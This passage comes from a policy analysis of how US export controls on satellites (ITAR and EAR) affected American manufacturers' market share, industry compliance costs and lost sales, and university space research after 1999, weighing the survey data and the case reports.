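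Hoffner also argues that the period before 1999 is a bad baseline because Commerce had been in charge for so short a time. Comparisons of the market before and after 1999 are largely comparisons between two periods of State Department control, and American companies had won most of the market during the first. However, State Department control could have done more harm in 2000 than in 1990, because the 1999 rules were stricter and customers by then had good European alternatives.

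The lag objection does not apply to orders, but the baseline objection still applies to the first part of 1995–99. Hoffner does not discuss the order figures for 2000, which are the hardest to reconcile with his argument.

The telecommunications crash is a less convincing explanation than Hoffner suggests. Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, Teledesic cancelled a planned constellation, and in 2002 customers awarded only nine contracts for communications satellites. But a slump that hit everyone equally would shrink the market without changing anyone's share. In the Air Force and Commerce figures, the average yearly revenue of American manufacturers was about a third lower in 2001–03 than in 1996–2000. World revenue was only 5% lower, and manufacturers outside the United States earned about 40% more. The crash could explain only part of this pattern, through its effect on constellations,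 which were an American speciality. The timing also fits badly, since the American share of geostationary orders fell in a year when the number of orders was rising.

Hoffner also argues that Europe and China were going to build satellites anyway, for security, employment and technology. Van Atta and colleagues agree that European companies had entered the market aggressively in the mid-1990s, before the rule changed. This competition would produce a gradual loss of share, and the launch figures for geostationary satellites do look gradual, but it would not by itself produce the sudden drop in orders.

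American rules had some influence on Europe's plans. Companies told the Air Force and Commerce team that the European Space Agency had paid for European parts partly to avoid ITAR. In one reported case, the agency studied the effect of ITAR for a year, and engineers then redesigned a star tracker, a sensor that works out which way a satellite is pointing, to use French components instead of American ones. Where ITAR encouraged a European competitor, that competitor's growth is part of the harm ITAR did to US makers, so an analyst who subtracted all European growth first would underestimate the harm. Hoffner asks in reply why Europe did not invest more in the 1980s, when ITAR also applied, and advocates of reform do not have a very good answer.

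### Which customers left

Van Atta and colleagues tried to get around these problems by looking at individual buyers. They found that most large operators bought from their own region, both before and after 1999. The American presence in Europe was already small before the change. Only one major customer, the Canadian operator Telesat, had permanently moved away from American manufacturers afterward. Telesat bought 15 American satellites before 1999, then three in a row from the European company Astrium. It told an American company, "We will not buy from US due to export controls."

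The Space Review also reports that Intelsat gave Astrium a contract in 2000 for fear of ITAR, but Intelsat later ordered another satellite from an American company. It says that Arabsat left its traditional builder, Lockheed Martin, in 2003, but Van Atta and colleagues say Arabsat had never bought an American satellite. Their account is probably the better one, because they worked from a database of sales.

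They concluded that no "compelling case" existed that export controls had caused the loss of share, and pointed instead to foreign competence and fluctuations in the business. This judgement is more independent than the industry's, and customer records are better evidence than totals. But counting only customers who left permanently misses new operators that never asked for an American bid and existing ones that moved a single order. They also warned that the lack of firm numbers did not make the industry's concerns unfounded. Licensing delays had worsened only recently and might not yet show up in the market data.

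### Satellites sold as "ITAR-free"

The Departments of Defense and State noted in 2012 that the United States was the only country that controlled the re-export of foreign satellites containing its parts. Buyers who wanted a Chinese launch therefore had a reason to avoid American components. Chinese launches were cheap, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* describes a Chinese bid to launch a satellite for the European operator Eutelsat at an estimated price up to 40% below those of Western competitors. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began to market an ITAR-free satellite, and its successor, Thales Alenia Space, took over the line.

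There were few ITAR-free satellites, although they became the standard example of how the controls had backfired. A US diplomatic cable, published as Scoop's *Blue Lantern Post-Shipment End Use Check*, lists three built for China by mid-2008: APStar 6, ChinaSat 6B and ChinaSat 9. In a typical year before 1999, customers awarded 15 to 25 competitive satellite contracts. The Space Review credits American export policy with helping Alcatel double its market share, from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004. The first ITAR-free satellite flew in April 2005, so if that share counts launches or revenue, none of the gain came from ITAR-free satellites.

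The State Department suspected that the satellites contained American parts, and began an inquiry in 2008. According to Reuters' *US squeezes French-led satellite maker over China*, the department warned Thales Alenia Space that it might refuse licences to the company's American suppliers unless the company cooperated more. In August 2013 the company dropped the "ITAR-free" label. SpaceNews reported the company's explanation that American suppliers had, since about 2000, been classifying parts as commercial or dual-use when ITAR covered them. The department accepted that any violations were the suppliers', not the company's.

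One supplier, Aeroflex of New York, agreed that summer to pay an $8 million fine, half of it suspended, to settle 158 alleged violations. From 2001 to 2003 it had shipped 100 radiation-hardened chips to France without the right licence. It had customised them for the Spacebus 4000, the model on which the ITAR-free satellites were based. SpaceNews quotes the department's charge that the chips had given China "a more reliable satellite capability".

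The best-known ITAR-free satellite therefore contained ITAR-controlled chips. Hoffner infers from the near-disappearance of such satellites by 2014 that they never mattered much, but this inference is weak because the American government had shut the product line down, and customers had not necessarily lost interest. The case is better evidence that European manufacturers still depended on some American components, even when they had a strong commercial reason to avoid them. It also counts against the controls' security record, because controlled chips reached China for years before anyone stopped them.

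### The $20.8 billion estimate

The Aerospace Industries Association (AIA) concluded that the 1999 change had cost US satellite manufacturers $20.8 billion between 1999 and 2009, equivalent to 27,893 jobs a year, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.S. Lost Thousands of Jobs, Billions of Dollars Because of Export Law*. The 2012 *Statement by AIA President & CEO Marion C. Blakey* rounded the total to $21 billion and gave about 9,000 direct jobs a year. The larger jobs figure presumably included suppliers and other businesses.

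SpacePolicyOnline gave the total without the method, but a simple calculation reproduces it. If American manufacturers had kept 63% of world satellite revenue in every year from 1999, they would have earned $14.3 billion more by the end of 2006, based on the yearly figures in the Air Force and Commerce study. The shortfall averaged $2.2 billion a year from 2001 to 2006, and three more years at that rate bring the total to $20.8 billion.

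The association may have calculated it differently, but an estimate this large implies that ITAR caused almost all of the loss. It counts revenue from satellites ordered before 1999, the end of the constellations, and all of Europe's progress as effects of the export rules. The estimate is better read as the value of the lost share than as the cost of the law.

The Space Review added up lost orders and contracts and reached a much smaller figure than the association's. It estimated that American companies had lost $1.5 billion to $3.0 billion in Chinese orders since 1999, and added three to six contracts elsewhere that executives said they had not bid for because they expected trouble with ITAR. The total was $2.5 billion to $6.0 billion, equal to between a fifth and a half of the shortfall from a constant 63% share, which was about $11.7 billion over the same years. The lost sales that companies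 reported in surveys also come to far less than the association's figure.

The bottom-up estimate also has faults. It relies on executives who wanted the rules changed, and it leaves out contracts that American companies bid for and lost, such as Telesat's. At least half of it is sales to China. Congress had meant to restrict those sales, and they needed a presidential waiver whichever department issued the licences. Without China, the estimate is $1 billion to $3 billion over about seven years.

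## Surveys of space firms and universities

Market shares show whose satellites customers bought, but not why, and they leave out sales that companies never attempted. The US government has twice surveyed the industry, and recipients were legally required to answer. The Air Force Research Laboratory and Department of Commerce published the results of the first survey, covering 2003 to 2006, in 2007. The second, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), covers 2009 to 2012, the last years before Congress let the president take satellites off the Munitions List.

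### Costs, delays and refusals in 2003–06

The Commerce Department sent the 2007 survey to 274 companies and business units, and 202 gave usable answers. Recipients who ignored it risked a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. These penalties should have kept companies with a grievance from dominating the replies, though the results still leave out about a quarter of the recipients.

The respondents spent an average of $49 million a year complying with export controls. Nearly two-thirds of this went to salaries and outside lawyers. Between 2003 and 2006, the yearly cost rose by 37% and the number of export-control staff grew from about 150 to about 220, while foreign sales rose only from $3.7 billion to $3.9 billion.

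Small suppliers paid the most relative to their exports. The survey team divided respondents into prime contractors, which sell finished satellites, launches or services; subcontractors, which make major components such as antennas; and suppliers of simpler parts and materials. Landry (2010) reanalysed the survey data in a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, *Exploring the Effects of International Traffic in Arms Regulations Restrictions on Innovation*, and gave sales for each group. The table combines those sales with the costs in the original report.

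| 2003–06 | Prime contractors | Subcontractors | Parts and materials suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respondents | 40 | 82 | 80 |
| Total compliance cost | $113 million | $58 million | $28 million |
| Average yearly cost per respondent | $705,000 | $178,000 | $87,000 |
| Cost as a share of foreign sales | 1.1% | 2.2% | 7.4% |
| Cost as a share of all space sales | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The suppliers' 7.4% is high largely because much of the cost is fixed. Someone has to learn the rules whether the company exports $1 million or $100 million. In 2006 a prime contractor had $16.6 million of foreign sales for each export-control employee, and a parts supplier had $1.3 million. The 7.4% also overstates the cost of exporting, because makers of listed parts pay some of these costs, such as State Department registration, even if they never export.

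The suppliers' compliance cost was small compared with their total space sales. But a company that earns about 5% of its space income abroad may reasonably decide that exporting isn't worth the trouble. Sixteen percent of all respondents had decided not to apply for licences, and 25% to 30% of each group had considered selling only to American customers.

Companies complained most about waiting. By their own account, the average time to get a technical assistance agreement rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 days in 2006. Technical discussions and bids had to wait for the agreement. The government also had to notify Congress of the largest sales, which according to one prime contractor brought the average wait to six months. One subcontractor had met foreign customers who would not award a contract until Congress had cleared the sale, but the government would not notify Congress until there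 was a contract.

These years may have been unusually slow, since the State Department's licensing sped up sharply just after the period the survey covers.

Refusals were rare. The survey team put them at under 1% of ITAR applications, but its yearly averages range from 0.8% to 1.4%, and its total of 67 refusals out of roughly 4,500 applications is about 1.5%. About a quarter of the refused applications were for Europe, Japan or Canada, and only 9%, or about six over four years, were for China. These figures are little help in judging how much technology the controls kept from China, because a company that expects a refusal has no reason to apply.

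Respondents said they had lost $2.35 billion in foreign sales because of ITAR licensing, an average of $588 million a year. The total includes sales lost to refusals, licence conditions and waiting, but the team attributed most of the loss to waiting.

Reported lost sales were therefore about twelve times the cost of compliance. This ratio overstates the relative loss to companies, because a company that loses a sale also saves the cost of making the product. Gross margins (what remains of sales after production costs) averaged about 25% across the respondents. If exports earned the same margin, the lost sales were worth about $147 million a year to the companies, or three times what they spent on compliance. The estimate of lost sales is much less certain than that of compliance costs, because companies can look up expenses such as legal fees but have to judge why a customer went elsewhere.

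### An industry that kept growing

Other results from the same survey, however, suggest that the industry was growing and mostly financially sound. Respondents' spending on space research rose by 23% between 2003 and 2006, and their space workforce grew by 22%. None reported layoffs due to export controls. Air Force analysts rated 70% of the companies with public accounts as low financial risks. The share was 77% among parts suppliers, which paid the most for compliance relative to their exports, and 54% among prime contractors. The riskiest prime contractors were mostly satellite-service companies with heavy start-up costs and debts.

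These results count against the claim that the controls were ruining the American space industry by 2006. They are weaker evidence about the harm to exports, because foreign customers accounted for only 6% to 10.5% of sales each year. Total sales rose by 44% over the period, and nearly all of the growth came from domestic customers, including the US government, so the industry could lose many of its foreign customers and still hire.

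The research figures are also hard to interpret. The federal government paid for about half of the research, so part of the increase reflects public budgets. Parts suppliers' self-funded research fell from 24% of sales to 19%, which Landry thought could be a sign of declining innovation. But their sales rose by 27% over the same years, so the amount they spent hardly changed. Another warning sign, according to the survey team, was that American manufacturers had not introduced a new satellite bus, the basic model they adapt for each customer, since 1999. European manufacturers had introduced three in five years, with direct investment from their governments.

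Landry found no significant evidence that ITAR directly affected space innovation. This does not establish that ITAR did no harm, because all the survey data came from after 1999 and the analysis could not have detected a drop in innovation when the rule changed. Landry also interviewed 17 people from small space companies, government and other organisations, seven of whom thought the effect was slight or absent.

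### Exports that nobody attempted

The 2014 survey was much larger, with answers from 3,780 companies, universities, non-profit organisations and government agencies. The Bureau of Industry and Security ran it for the Air Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates American spy satellites. Of the respondents, 995 had used the export control system for space products or services between 2009 and 2012, and 39% of those did so less than once a year.

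Thirty-five percent of the 995 users said they had lost sales to foreign competitors because of the controls. Each respondent chose a range for the value of its losses, and the bureau added up the lower and upper ends to get a total of $988 million to $2 billion over four years. Most of the losses were small, with 226 respondents reporting less than $2 million each. Two reported more than $100 million each, so at least $200 million of the total rests on two organisations' estimates.

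| | 2007 survey | 2014 survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years covered | 2003–06 | 2009–12 |
| Completed answers | 202 | 3,780, including 995 users of the export system |
| Rules blamed | ITAR | ITAR and EAR together |
| What respondents counted | Sales lost because of the licensing process | Sales opportunities lost to foreign competitors |
| Reported loss | $2.35 billion | $988 million to $2 billion |
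| Average per year | $588 million | $247 million to $500 million |

The later figure is lower even though that survey reached far more organisations and covered both sets of rules. Faster licensing after 2006 may be part of the reason. However, the questions and respondents were different, so the two totals do not measure a trend.

The 2014 survey also gave respondents a list of eight ways in which export controls might have harmed them. At least one was chosen by 514 organisations, including 118 that were not current users of the export system. The remaining 396 made up 40% of the 995 current users, and the other 60% chose none.

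The most common answer, from 336 organisations, was that they had avoided exporting products or services subject to ITAR. Another 201 said the same about the EAR, though the two groups probably overlap. 128 said the controls had helped to create foreign competitors, 83 said they had dropped or altered a line of business, and 19 said they had moved production or research abroad.

The 2014 survey is most useful on this kind of avoidance, which does not appear in licence records. Some of the avoidance was overcompliance. One large company turned down an order for magnets from a Canadian maker of satellite products. The customer had said that the magnets were not controlled, but the company found the rules hard to interpret and decided not to take the risk. A small company avoided exports under the EAR because it "did not feel that we could get approval", though the 2007 survey had found that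 the government refused few ITAR applications. Of the 201 organisations that avoided EAR exports, 27 mentioned ITAR in their explanations, so some apparently did not distinguish between the two.

Some avoidance was reasonable. Several respondents had given up on China and India because of the EAR, and the government did mean to restrict exports to China, at least. Others had worked out that a small order would not cover the cost of the licence, or had foreign customers who asked them to leave ITAR parts out of their bids.

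A few answers suggest that the controls sometimes pushed technology abroad. One very small company said European and Japanese firms were licensing its technology and building their own thrusters because it had so much trouble selling outside the United States. A very large company kept a full production line in France for its non-American customers. The government may well have approved such transfers, but they still let foreign companies make things they might otherwise have bought.

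### Universities

Forty-six of the 995 users were universities. Twenty-eight percent of the universities had altered their research spending because of export controls, compared with 9% of the commercial users. The universities were also more likely than the commercial users to have avoided space products or services subject to the EAR (24% compared with 15%).

The 28% represents 13 of only 46 universities. At the companies' rate, it would have been about four, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in avoiding EAR items could more easily be due to chance, since it is 11 universities compared with about seven at the companies' rate.

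The Bureau of Industry and Security thought this was probably because universities mostly encounter export controls through foreign students and professors in the United States. Only eight of the 46 universities made products. The others provided services or did research, so they dealt more often with deemed exports than with shipments. In their comments, many universities said they had not pursued certain projects because the rules restricted work with foreign universities or barred non-citizens from taking part.

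This is the best survey evidence that the controls changed university research, but it doesn't show by how much. "Altered" could mean cancelling a programme or moving a small sum to a project with fewer restrictions. The base also excludes universities that had avoided controlled work altogether, and these may have changed their research the most.

### Lost sales and lost market share

In 2002–06, American manufacturers earned about $2.2 billion a year less than they would have if their share of world satellite revenue had stayed at 63%. That shortfall is nearly four times the $588 million a year that companies reported losing in the 2007 survey.

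The two figures measure different things, so they do not show that ITAR caused about a quarter of the fall. The shortfall covers only satellite manufacturing, but includes revenue lost for any reason. The survey figure also covers components, services and ground equipment, but includes only losses that companies blamed on the licensing process. It excludes what the Air Force Research Laboratory and Department of Commerce called lost market opportunities. If a foreign operator never asked for an American bid, the lost revenue would therefore count toward the shortfall but not the survey figure.

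The lag between order and launch is another reason the figures differ. The survey may also have counted some losses twice. If a prime contractor lost a satellite order and its antenna maker lost the antenna order that went with it, both could have reported the loss.

The comparison still helps check the largest claims. Companies that wanted the rules changed had an incentive to recall their losses, yet the losses they reported equal only about a quarter of the shortfall. For ITAR to explain all of it, the opportunities that the survey left out would have to be worth nearly three times the reported lost sales. That is possible, but nobody has produced evidence for it. At $588 million a year, losses from 1999 to 2009 would total about $6.5 billion, less than a third of the $20.8 billion that the Aerospace Industries Association put forward.

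### Interested parties and leading questions

Most of the people involved in these surveys had a stake in the answers. In 2007, 53% of respondents thought that some or all of their products should not be under either ITAR or the EAR. The Aerospace Industries Association and the Satellite Industry Association, which both campaigned for reform, helped review the questionnaire and the list of recipients. The Commerce Department also had a stake, because reform would put satellites back under its control. Its 2014 report came out three months before the final rules that did so, and included a chapter on the benefits of the change.

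This does not mean that respondents invented their losses. In the 2007 questionnaire, they were asked for the licence number, the customer and, if known, the winning competitor for each lost sale, which would make a false claim easier to catch. But they could also give estimates, and the published report gives only yearly totals for these sales, so outsiders cannot check whether a customer left because of ITAR or because of the price.

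The form of the questions also mattered. The 2014 list of harms had no entry for benefits, such as protection from foreign copying, and did not ask respondents to weigh export controls against other problems. A fairer question in the 2007 survey asked what made foreign products competitive, and offered cost, quality, performance and subsidies as answers alongside export licensing. According to Landry, respondents chose licensing 256 times and cost 154 times. This result is better evidence than the 2014 list because respondents could have blamed something else.

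Companies also answered an open-ended question in 2007 about the main barriers to selling abroad. Export controls made up 58% of the answers, compared with 16% for foreign governments' preference for domestic suppliers. However, the question came directly after 17 pages about export licensing, so respondents would already have had the subject in mind.

The answers to Landry's survey depended heavily on the question. When asked what the government could do to make companies more competitive, 52% of responses concerned ITAR or export controls. When asked what companies planned to do over the next five years, only 4% did, and far more mentioned new products or better processes. Both sets of answers may be honest, since companies control their products but not ITAR. But an analyst who saw only the first question would think that export controls dominated the industry's concerns. The interviews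 had a similar problem. Of the 28 recommendations that interviewees made for improving innovation, 23 were about ITAR, and Landry thought this was probably because they knew what the study was about.

Both surveys lacked a comparison group because they covered only the space industry, and only years when ITAR applied to every satellite. Better questions would not have fixed this. A company asked in 2007 about a lost customer could say that licensing had been slow, but it could not know whether the customer would have stayed if Commerce Department rules had applied instead.

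The 2007 survey comes closest to a comparison because it covered both ITAR and the EAR. Over four years, companies reported losses equal to about 18% of licensed sales under ITAR and 0.3% under the EAR. The same companies answered both questions on the same form, so a general dislike of export controls cannot easily explain the gap. The gap suggests that ITAR licensing in particular drove companies' complaints. But the products were different, because the EAR covered no satellites at the time, and licensed sales under the EAR were only $210 million, compared with $13.3 billion under ITAR.

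The sales figures behind these percentages are also rough. For 2005, respondents attributed $6.2 billion of sales to ITAR licences but reported only $2.7 billion of foreign sales in total, perhaps because some counted the full value of multiyear contracts.

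## Case reports from university space research

More than a quarter of universities in the 2014 survey said they had altered their research spending because of export controls. Case reports show what happened inside the projects, which the survey figures don't. Many of the early reports come from the Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), an association of research universities, which held a session on ITAR in February 2001 and gave out papers on its members' problems.

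### What universities reported in 2001

COGR's *Summary of ITAR Dilemma* (2001) reports that contractors and federal funding agencies were insisting on an export licence before American researchers could tell a foreign student what size an instrument had to be, which connectors to use, or where to put the bolt holes.

COGR's *Examples of University Problems* (2001) describes a NASA mission for which a European university was building an instrument at its own government's expense. The Europeans had fallen behind schedule, and each month of delay would cost NASA $1 million. An American scientist could have travelled to Europe to help, but the NASA project officer hesitated to authorise the trip, and the scientist's university could not rule out needing a licence.

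At another university, a team was testing devices for growing cells on the International Space Station. Its contract had no restrictions on foreign nationals. When the defence contractor that had hired the team learned that a key member was Canadian, it told the university that this person must stop work. The contractor later suggested a control plan under which the Canadian could continue. The university refused because it could not predict which other foreign nationals might join the project.

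A Chinese postdoctoral researcher wrote software for Gravity Probe B, a NASA-funded satellite project to test Einstein's theory of gravity. NASA reviewed the software and a report on it, stamped both "ITAR-controlled", and insisted that the researcher needed a licence to read its comments. In another case, a company wanted to pay for tests of a rocket fuel that a Turkish graduate student had invented, but said it would need a licence to share information with the student.

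Some projects did not go ahead. A doctoral student built a small satellite from parts bought at an electronics shop, and its design was on the web. A space centre in Moscow offered to launch it for free, but ITAR did not seem to allow that, and a private launch would have cost $500,000 to $2 million. Another university turned down about $3 million from the Egyptian government, which wanted satellite readings of the moon's phases to set the dates of Muslim holy days.

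COGR's *The Goal Protecting Fundamental Research* (2001) reports that academics whose work touched on satellites were declining to speak at conferences abroad and refusing visits from foreign colleagues. Stanford News reported that satellite programmes were on hold at Stanford, Caltech, MIT and several other universities, and that the parties to a solar research contract with Japanese and Lockheed scientists could not sign it.

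COGR was campaigning to free university research from ITAR. Its examples don't name the universities and give only their side, so outsiders cannot check them. They are specific enough to be credible, however, and they resemble a case in which the researcher is named. Lohmeyer and colleagues report that in 1999 Thomas Zurbuchen, a Swiss professor at the University of Michigan, had to leave the project he led, an instrument for MESSENGER, NASA's mission to Mercury. He could rejoin only after he got a green card. His laboratory later became a US-only space with locked doors.

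### Why an instrument could count as a munition

Universities had assumed that the fundamental research exclusion protected this kind of work. COGR traced the problem to an argument by at least one federal agency that the exclusion covers only the written results of research, not hardware such as instruments. The agency reasoned that an instrument that will fly on a satellite is part of a spacecraft system, and spacecraft systems are on the Munitions List. By this reasoning, a sensor that a university designs and builds for open science is a munition, even if it does nothing to help the satellite fly.

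COGR objected that NSDD 189, the 1985 directive on fundamental research, defines such research as the conduct of science, and that this must include the equipment. But the directive's policy concerns the "products" of research and the information it generates, and ITAR's exclusion for fundamental research is part of its definition of public-domain information. Neither text clearly covers equipment, so the agency probably had the better reading on that point.

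COGR had a stronger case against treating anything that flies on a satellite as a munition. It said ITAR required any item added to the munitions list after 1984 to be designed for military use and not have mainly civilian uses. An instrument for studying particles around Mercury would surely not meet that requirement. COGR also argued that the State Department did not name scientific satellites on the list until its 1999 rules.

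The department disagreed, and in a notice published in the Federal Register (2002) it maintained that it had long controlled scientific satellites and that the 1999 transfer had affected only commercial communications satellites. This contradicts the usual account, in which Congress transferred scientific satellites too. *ITAR Regulation of Research Satellites Generates Concern* (American Institute of Physics, 2001) gives a version of that account, in which NSDD 189 had governed research satellites until the 1999 law.

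The department may well have been right about the law. Congress transferred the satellites that were on the Commerce list, and COGR itself noted that this list had not named scientific ones. If so, much of the harm to universities after 1999 came from new wording and from more cautious contractors and agencies, rather than from the transfer itself.

### What the 2002 exemption covered

In 2001, Representatives Sherwood Boehlert and Ralph Hall wrote to the president that the harm to research satellites was unintended and should be "relatively easy" to correct, according to AIP. After months of talks with NASA, the Defense Department and other agencies, the State Department published an exemption for universities on 29 March 2002. It allowed them to export some scientific hardware and give some technical help without a licence or registration.

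| | Covered | Left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may export | Accredited US universities | Companies and national laboratories |
| Hardware | Satellites, instruments and parts made only for fundamental research, if everything about them will be published | Anything on the international list of missile technology, or that ITAR classes as "significant military equipment" |
| Who may receive it | Universities and government or government-funded research centres in NATO, the European Union, the European Space Agency's member states and major non-NATO allies | Companies, and all institutions in other countries, such as Russia and China |
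| People involved | Nationals of those countries only | Everyone else, even if they work at an approved institution |
| Technical help | Discussing how to assemble the hardware or fit it to a scientific satellite | Fitting the satellite to its rocket, and sharing any technical data that ITAR otherwise controls |

The exemption had a strict nationality condition. A French laboratory qualified, but not if the collaboration included an Indian postdoctoral researcher. The exemption also applied to discussions inside the United States, so a university could use it to discuss assembling an instrument with a visiting French scientist but not with an Indian student.

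The permission to give technical help mattered because the State Department could treat such help as a "defense service" even when it involved only public information. After 2002, the scientist in COGR's first example could probably have made the trip to Europe without a licence.

The exemption did not help the student who needed the satellite maker's drawing, because the drawing was controlled technical data that belonged to a company. According to AIP's *State Department Issues ITAR Amendment* (2002), the rule applied only to university-based space research, so a company or national laboratory working on the same mission still needed its own authority to share data. NASA told its partners that an agreement between NASA and a foreign space agency did not remove a contractor's need for a technical assistance agreement.

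Steven Squyres, the Cornell astronomer who led the science on NASA's Spirit and Opportunity Mars rovers, told a House subcommittee in March 2008 that the project had turned away talented students and postdoctoral researchers from Denmark and Canada because of ITAR. Both countries are in NATO, so their nationals were eligible under the 2002 exemption. They were probably turned away anyway because a NASA laboratory and its contractors, which the exemption did not cover, had built the rovers.

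### The workshop of September 2007

In November 2006, NASA's head of science, Mary Cleave, asked the National Research Council to bring the two sides together. More than 60 people met in Washington on 12 and 13 September 2007, including space scientists, university and company export-control officers, and officials from NASA, State and Commerce. They discussed case studies in three sessions, one each on work inside the United States, dealings with people abroad, and licences and technical assistance agreements. Finarelli and Alexander, who summarised the meeting, say one aim was to find out how much the problems came from the way officials applied the rules and how much from misunderstanding.

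The House Committee on Science and Technology's hearing briefing paper, *Impacts of U.S. Export Control Policies on Science and Technology Activities* (2009), quotes the summary's later chapters at length. Some professors had begun to "dumb down" their courses because they feared that discussing their own research in class might violate ITAR. Some universities had decided not to pursue projects that needed ITAR licences, or had kept foreign students and researchers out of space projects.

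The fear about teaching had some basis, because ITAR does not define which principles count as "general" or "commonly taught". The University of Nevada, Reno's *Export controls and educational information* warns that ITAR's exclusion for teaching may be narrower than the EAR's, and that a discussion after class could become a controlled defense service. The exclusion clearly covers a lecture on orbits, but it less clearly covers a professor's explanation of how to fix a fault in a particular star tracker.

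The workshop summary also called compliance an "unfunded mandate". The government caps what it pays universities for overheads, so they had to pay to train staff, keep records and negotiate with the State Department themselves. Waiting for approvals also burdened them. By the time of the workshop, the State Department's backlog had passed 10,000 open cases, a level it reached in late 2006, and the median time to process an application had doubled since 2002, from 13 days to 26.

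Foreign partners were also growing wary of the United States, which the summary described as an increasingly undesirable partner. They disliked the delays and did not want American law to govern their own work. Some of the foreign participants speculated that closely integrated projects for human space exploration would be impossible without relief from ITAR. Those participants wanted the rules relaxed, but a safety task force for the International Space Station, also reporting in 2007, called ITAR restrictions and the partners' objections to signing technical assistance agreements a threat to the station's safe operation. A NASA official later said, as an example, that if a European or Japanese cargo ship had a problem while docking, its engineers and American ones would have to exchange technical data immediately.

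The workshop summary records what participants said. It is not a consensus report, so they did not have to agree on which problems mattered most. The observation that institutions burden themselves by reading ITAR conservatively is more persuasive than most of the complaints, because it is partly a criticism of the institutions that were complaining.

### Three sources of harm

The cases have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another. Sometimes the rule itself forbids what a university wants to do, and sometimes a contractor or sponsor imposes the restriction. In other cases, the researcher or university holds back because nobody knows whether the rule applies.

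| Case | Main source of harm | Would the 2002 exemption have helped? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign students who needed bolt-hole positions | Text of the rule | No, because the data came from a company |
| Student satellite with a free Russian launch | Text of the rule | No, because Russia was not an approved country |
| Zurbuchen's removal from his own instrument | Text of the rule, probably | Perhaps, because Switzerland belongs to the European Space Agency |
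| Canadian told to stop work | Contractor | Probably not, because it did not cover contractors |
| Chinese researcher who could not read NASA's comments | Sponsor | No, because China was not an approved country |
| Turkish student's rocket fuel | Sponsor | No, because it covered satellites and instruments, not fuel |
| Scientist unsure about a trip to Europe | Uncertainty | Probably |
| Professors who simplified their courses | Uncertainty | No, because it did not define what they could teach |

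Some of these classifications are debatable. A contractor may be applying the rules correctly, and one that demands an unnecessary licence may be unsure whether it is required. Contractors also have little reason to risk a violation, since Lohmeyer and colleagues put the criminal fine at up to $1 million for each one, while excluding a student mostly harms the student and the university.

When the text of a rule causes harm, only changing the text will help. AAU and COGR (2013), writing for the main associations of research universities, strongly supported moving satellites to the EAR, which the government did the following year. According to Abbey and Lane's *United States Space Policy*, David Garner, a retired Air Force colonel who had helped draft the ITAR satellite rules, said in 2007 that the drafters never intended to put almost all satellite systems and components on the Munitions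 List. But some of the rules' effects, such as keeping satellite data from Chinese nationals, were intended.

When contractors or sponsors cause the harm, the remedy is to change contracts and the instructions that agencies give their staff. In 2008 a senior Pentagon official urged programme managers to state in their calls for proposals whether a project would include restricted work. A university could then decide whether to accept such work before it bid, instead of learning halfway through that a Canadian had to leave the project. Instructions to agency staff can also stop sponsors from adding restrictions on publication or nationality that the rules do not require.

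Universities that are unsure whether they need a licence need clear guidance and quick rulings. The 2002 notice invited them to ask the State Department for advisory opinions. But under the 2001 rules, helping a European university finish a satellite instrument may well have needed a licence, so a ruling could have ended the doubt and still stopped the trip. The uncertainty also outlasted the satellite dispute. A list kept by AUECO, the association of university export-control officers, includes a May 2020 Government Accountability Office report whose title says that State and Commerce should improve their guidance to universities.

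### Were the problems misreadings of the law?

The State Department mainly replied that the universities had misunderstood the rules. In a 2002 notice, it insisted that it did not regulate fundamental research and that this had not changed in 1999. Hardy likewise advised universities in 2004 that they could share information with foreign students without a licence if it came from fundamental research.

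Some of the claims in circulation were wrong. COGR had heard people say that any publication or discussion of satellite technology needed the State Department's approval. Stanford News described scientific satellites as "significant military equipment", but by COGR's reading of the list, that label applied only to satellites meant for foreign armed forces and to data for making spacecraft.

However, government officials caused some of the confusion. COGR complained that staff at NASA and the State Department seemed unaware of the exclusions for research and published information. In Times Higher Education's *Spy paranoia hits research*, officials said that a foreign student's involvement in satellite work counted as an export unless the student had a licence, which could take six months to get. A professor who faces a possible prison sentence cannot safely rely on a reading of the rules that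 officials contradict. The reply also fails for cases caused by the text of the rules, such as a company's drawing, which was a controlled input even when everyone understood the law.

The reply does weaken the cases as evidence against having any controls, because overcompliance caused some of the losses, such as cuts to lectures that were always legal.

### How often it happened

Case reports are good evidence of how export rules cause harm, which market statistics and survey percentages cannot show. In the Gravity Probe B case, a routine review led to a stamp on a document, which left a researcher unable to read comments on his or her own work. One well-documented case is also enough to refute a claim that the rules never affected open research.

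These case reports are poor evidence of how often export controls disrupted university space projects. COGR collected examples of problems, so universities whose satellite projects went smoothly had nothing to contribute. Nobody reported how many projects were under way in 2001, so the examples can't be turned into a rate. Later reports show that the problems persisted, but not how common they were. The National Academies' *Examining Core Elements of International Research Collaboration* (2011) reports that ITAR still made it hard for Stanford's space scientists to collaborate internationally. Tarantino, the head of a space research association, wrote in the letter *ITAR Harms Science* that all 102 member universities voted for reform in 2008. That vote shows how widely universities opposed the rules, but not how many projects the rules had damaged.

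Lohmeyer and colleagues cite one attempt to tally refused contracts. MIT had turned down a little over $3 million of contracts in two years because of restrictions on publication or nationality, and Berkeley had turned down $500,000. Each sum was less than 1% of that university's research budget. But most of the refused contracts were in engineering and computer science, so a department such as aerospace engineering could lose a much larger share of its work. The tally also leaves out contracts that nobody applied for.

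## Deemed exports at universities: audits, rule changes and prosecutions

While universities were still arguing with the State Department about satellites, a second dispute began, this time under the EAR, over laboratory equipment that many of them had owned for years. In March 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general, its internal auditor, warned that foreign students and researchers could learn to use controlled equipment on American campuses without anyone applying for a licence. BIS asked for comments on stricter rules in 2005. It received 311, most of them hostile, and dropped the idea in May 2006.

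### What the inspector general found

Congress had ordered the inspectors general of several departments to report each year on whether export controls kept sensitive technology from countries of concern. Inspectors visited nine universities, including MIT, Stanford and Caltech, for the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology* (2004). Most of the officials they met had never considered that teaching a foreign researcher to run a controlled machine might be a deemed export. Others had considered it but believed that the fundamental research exclusion covered it. BIS disagreed because it treated such know-how as a controlled input to research, not a result of it.

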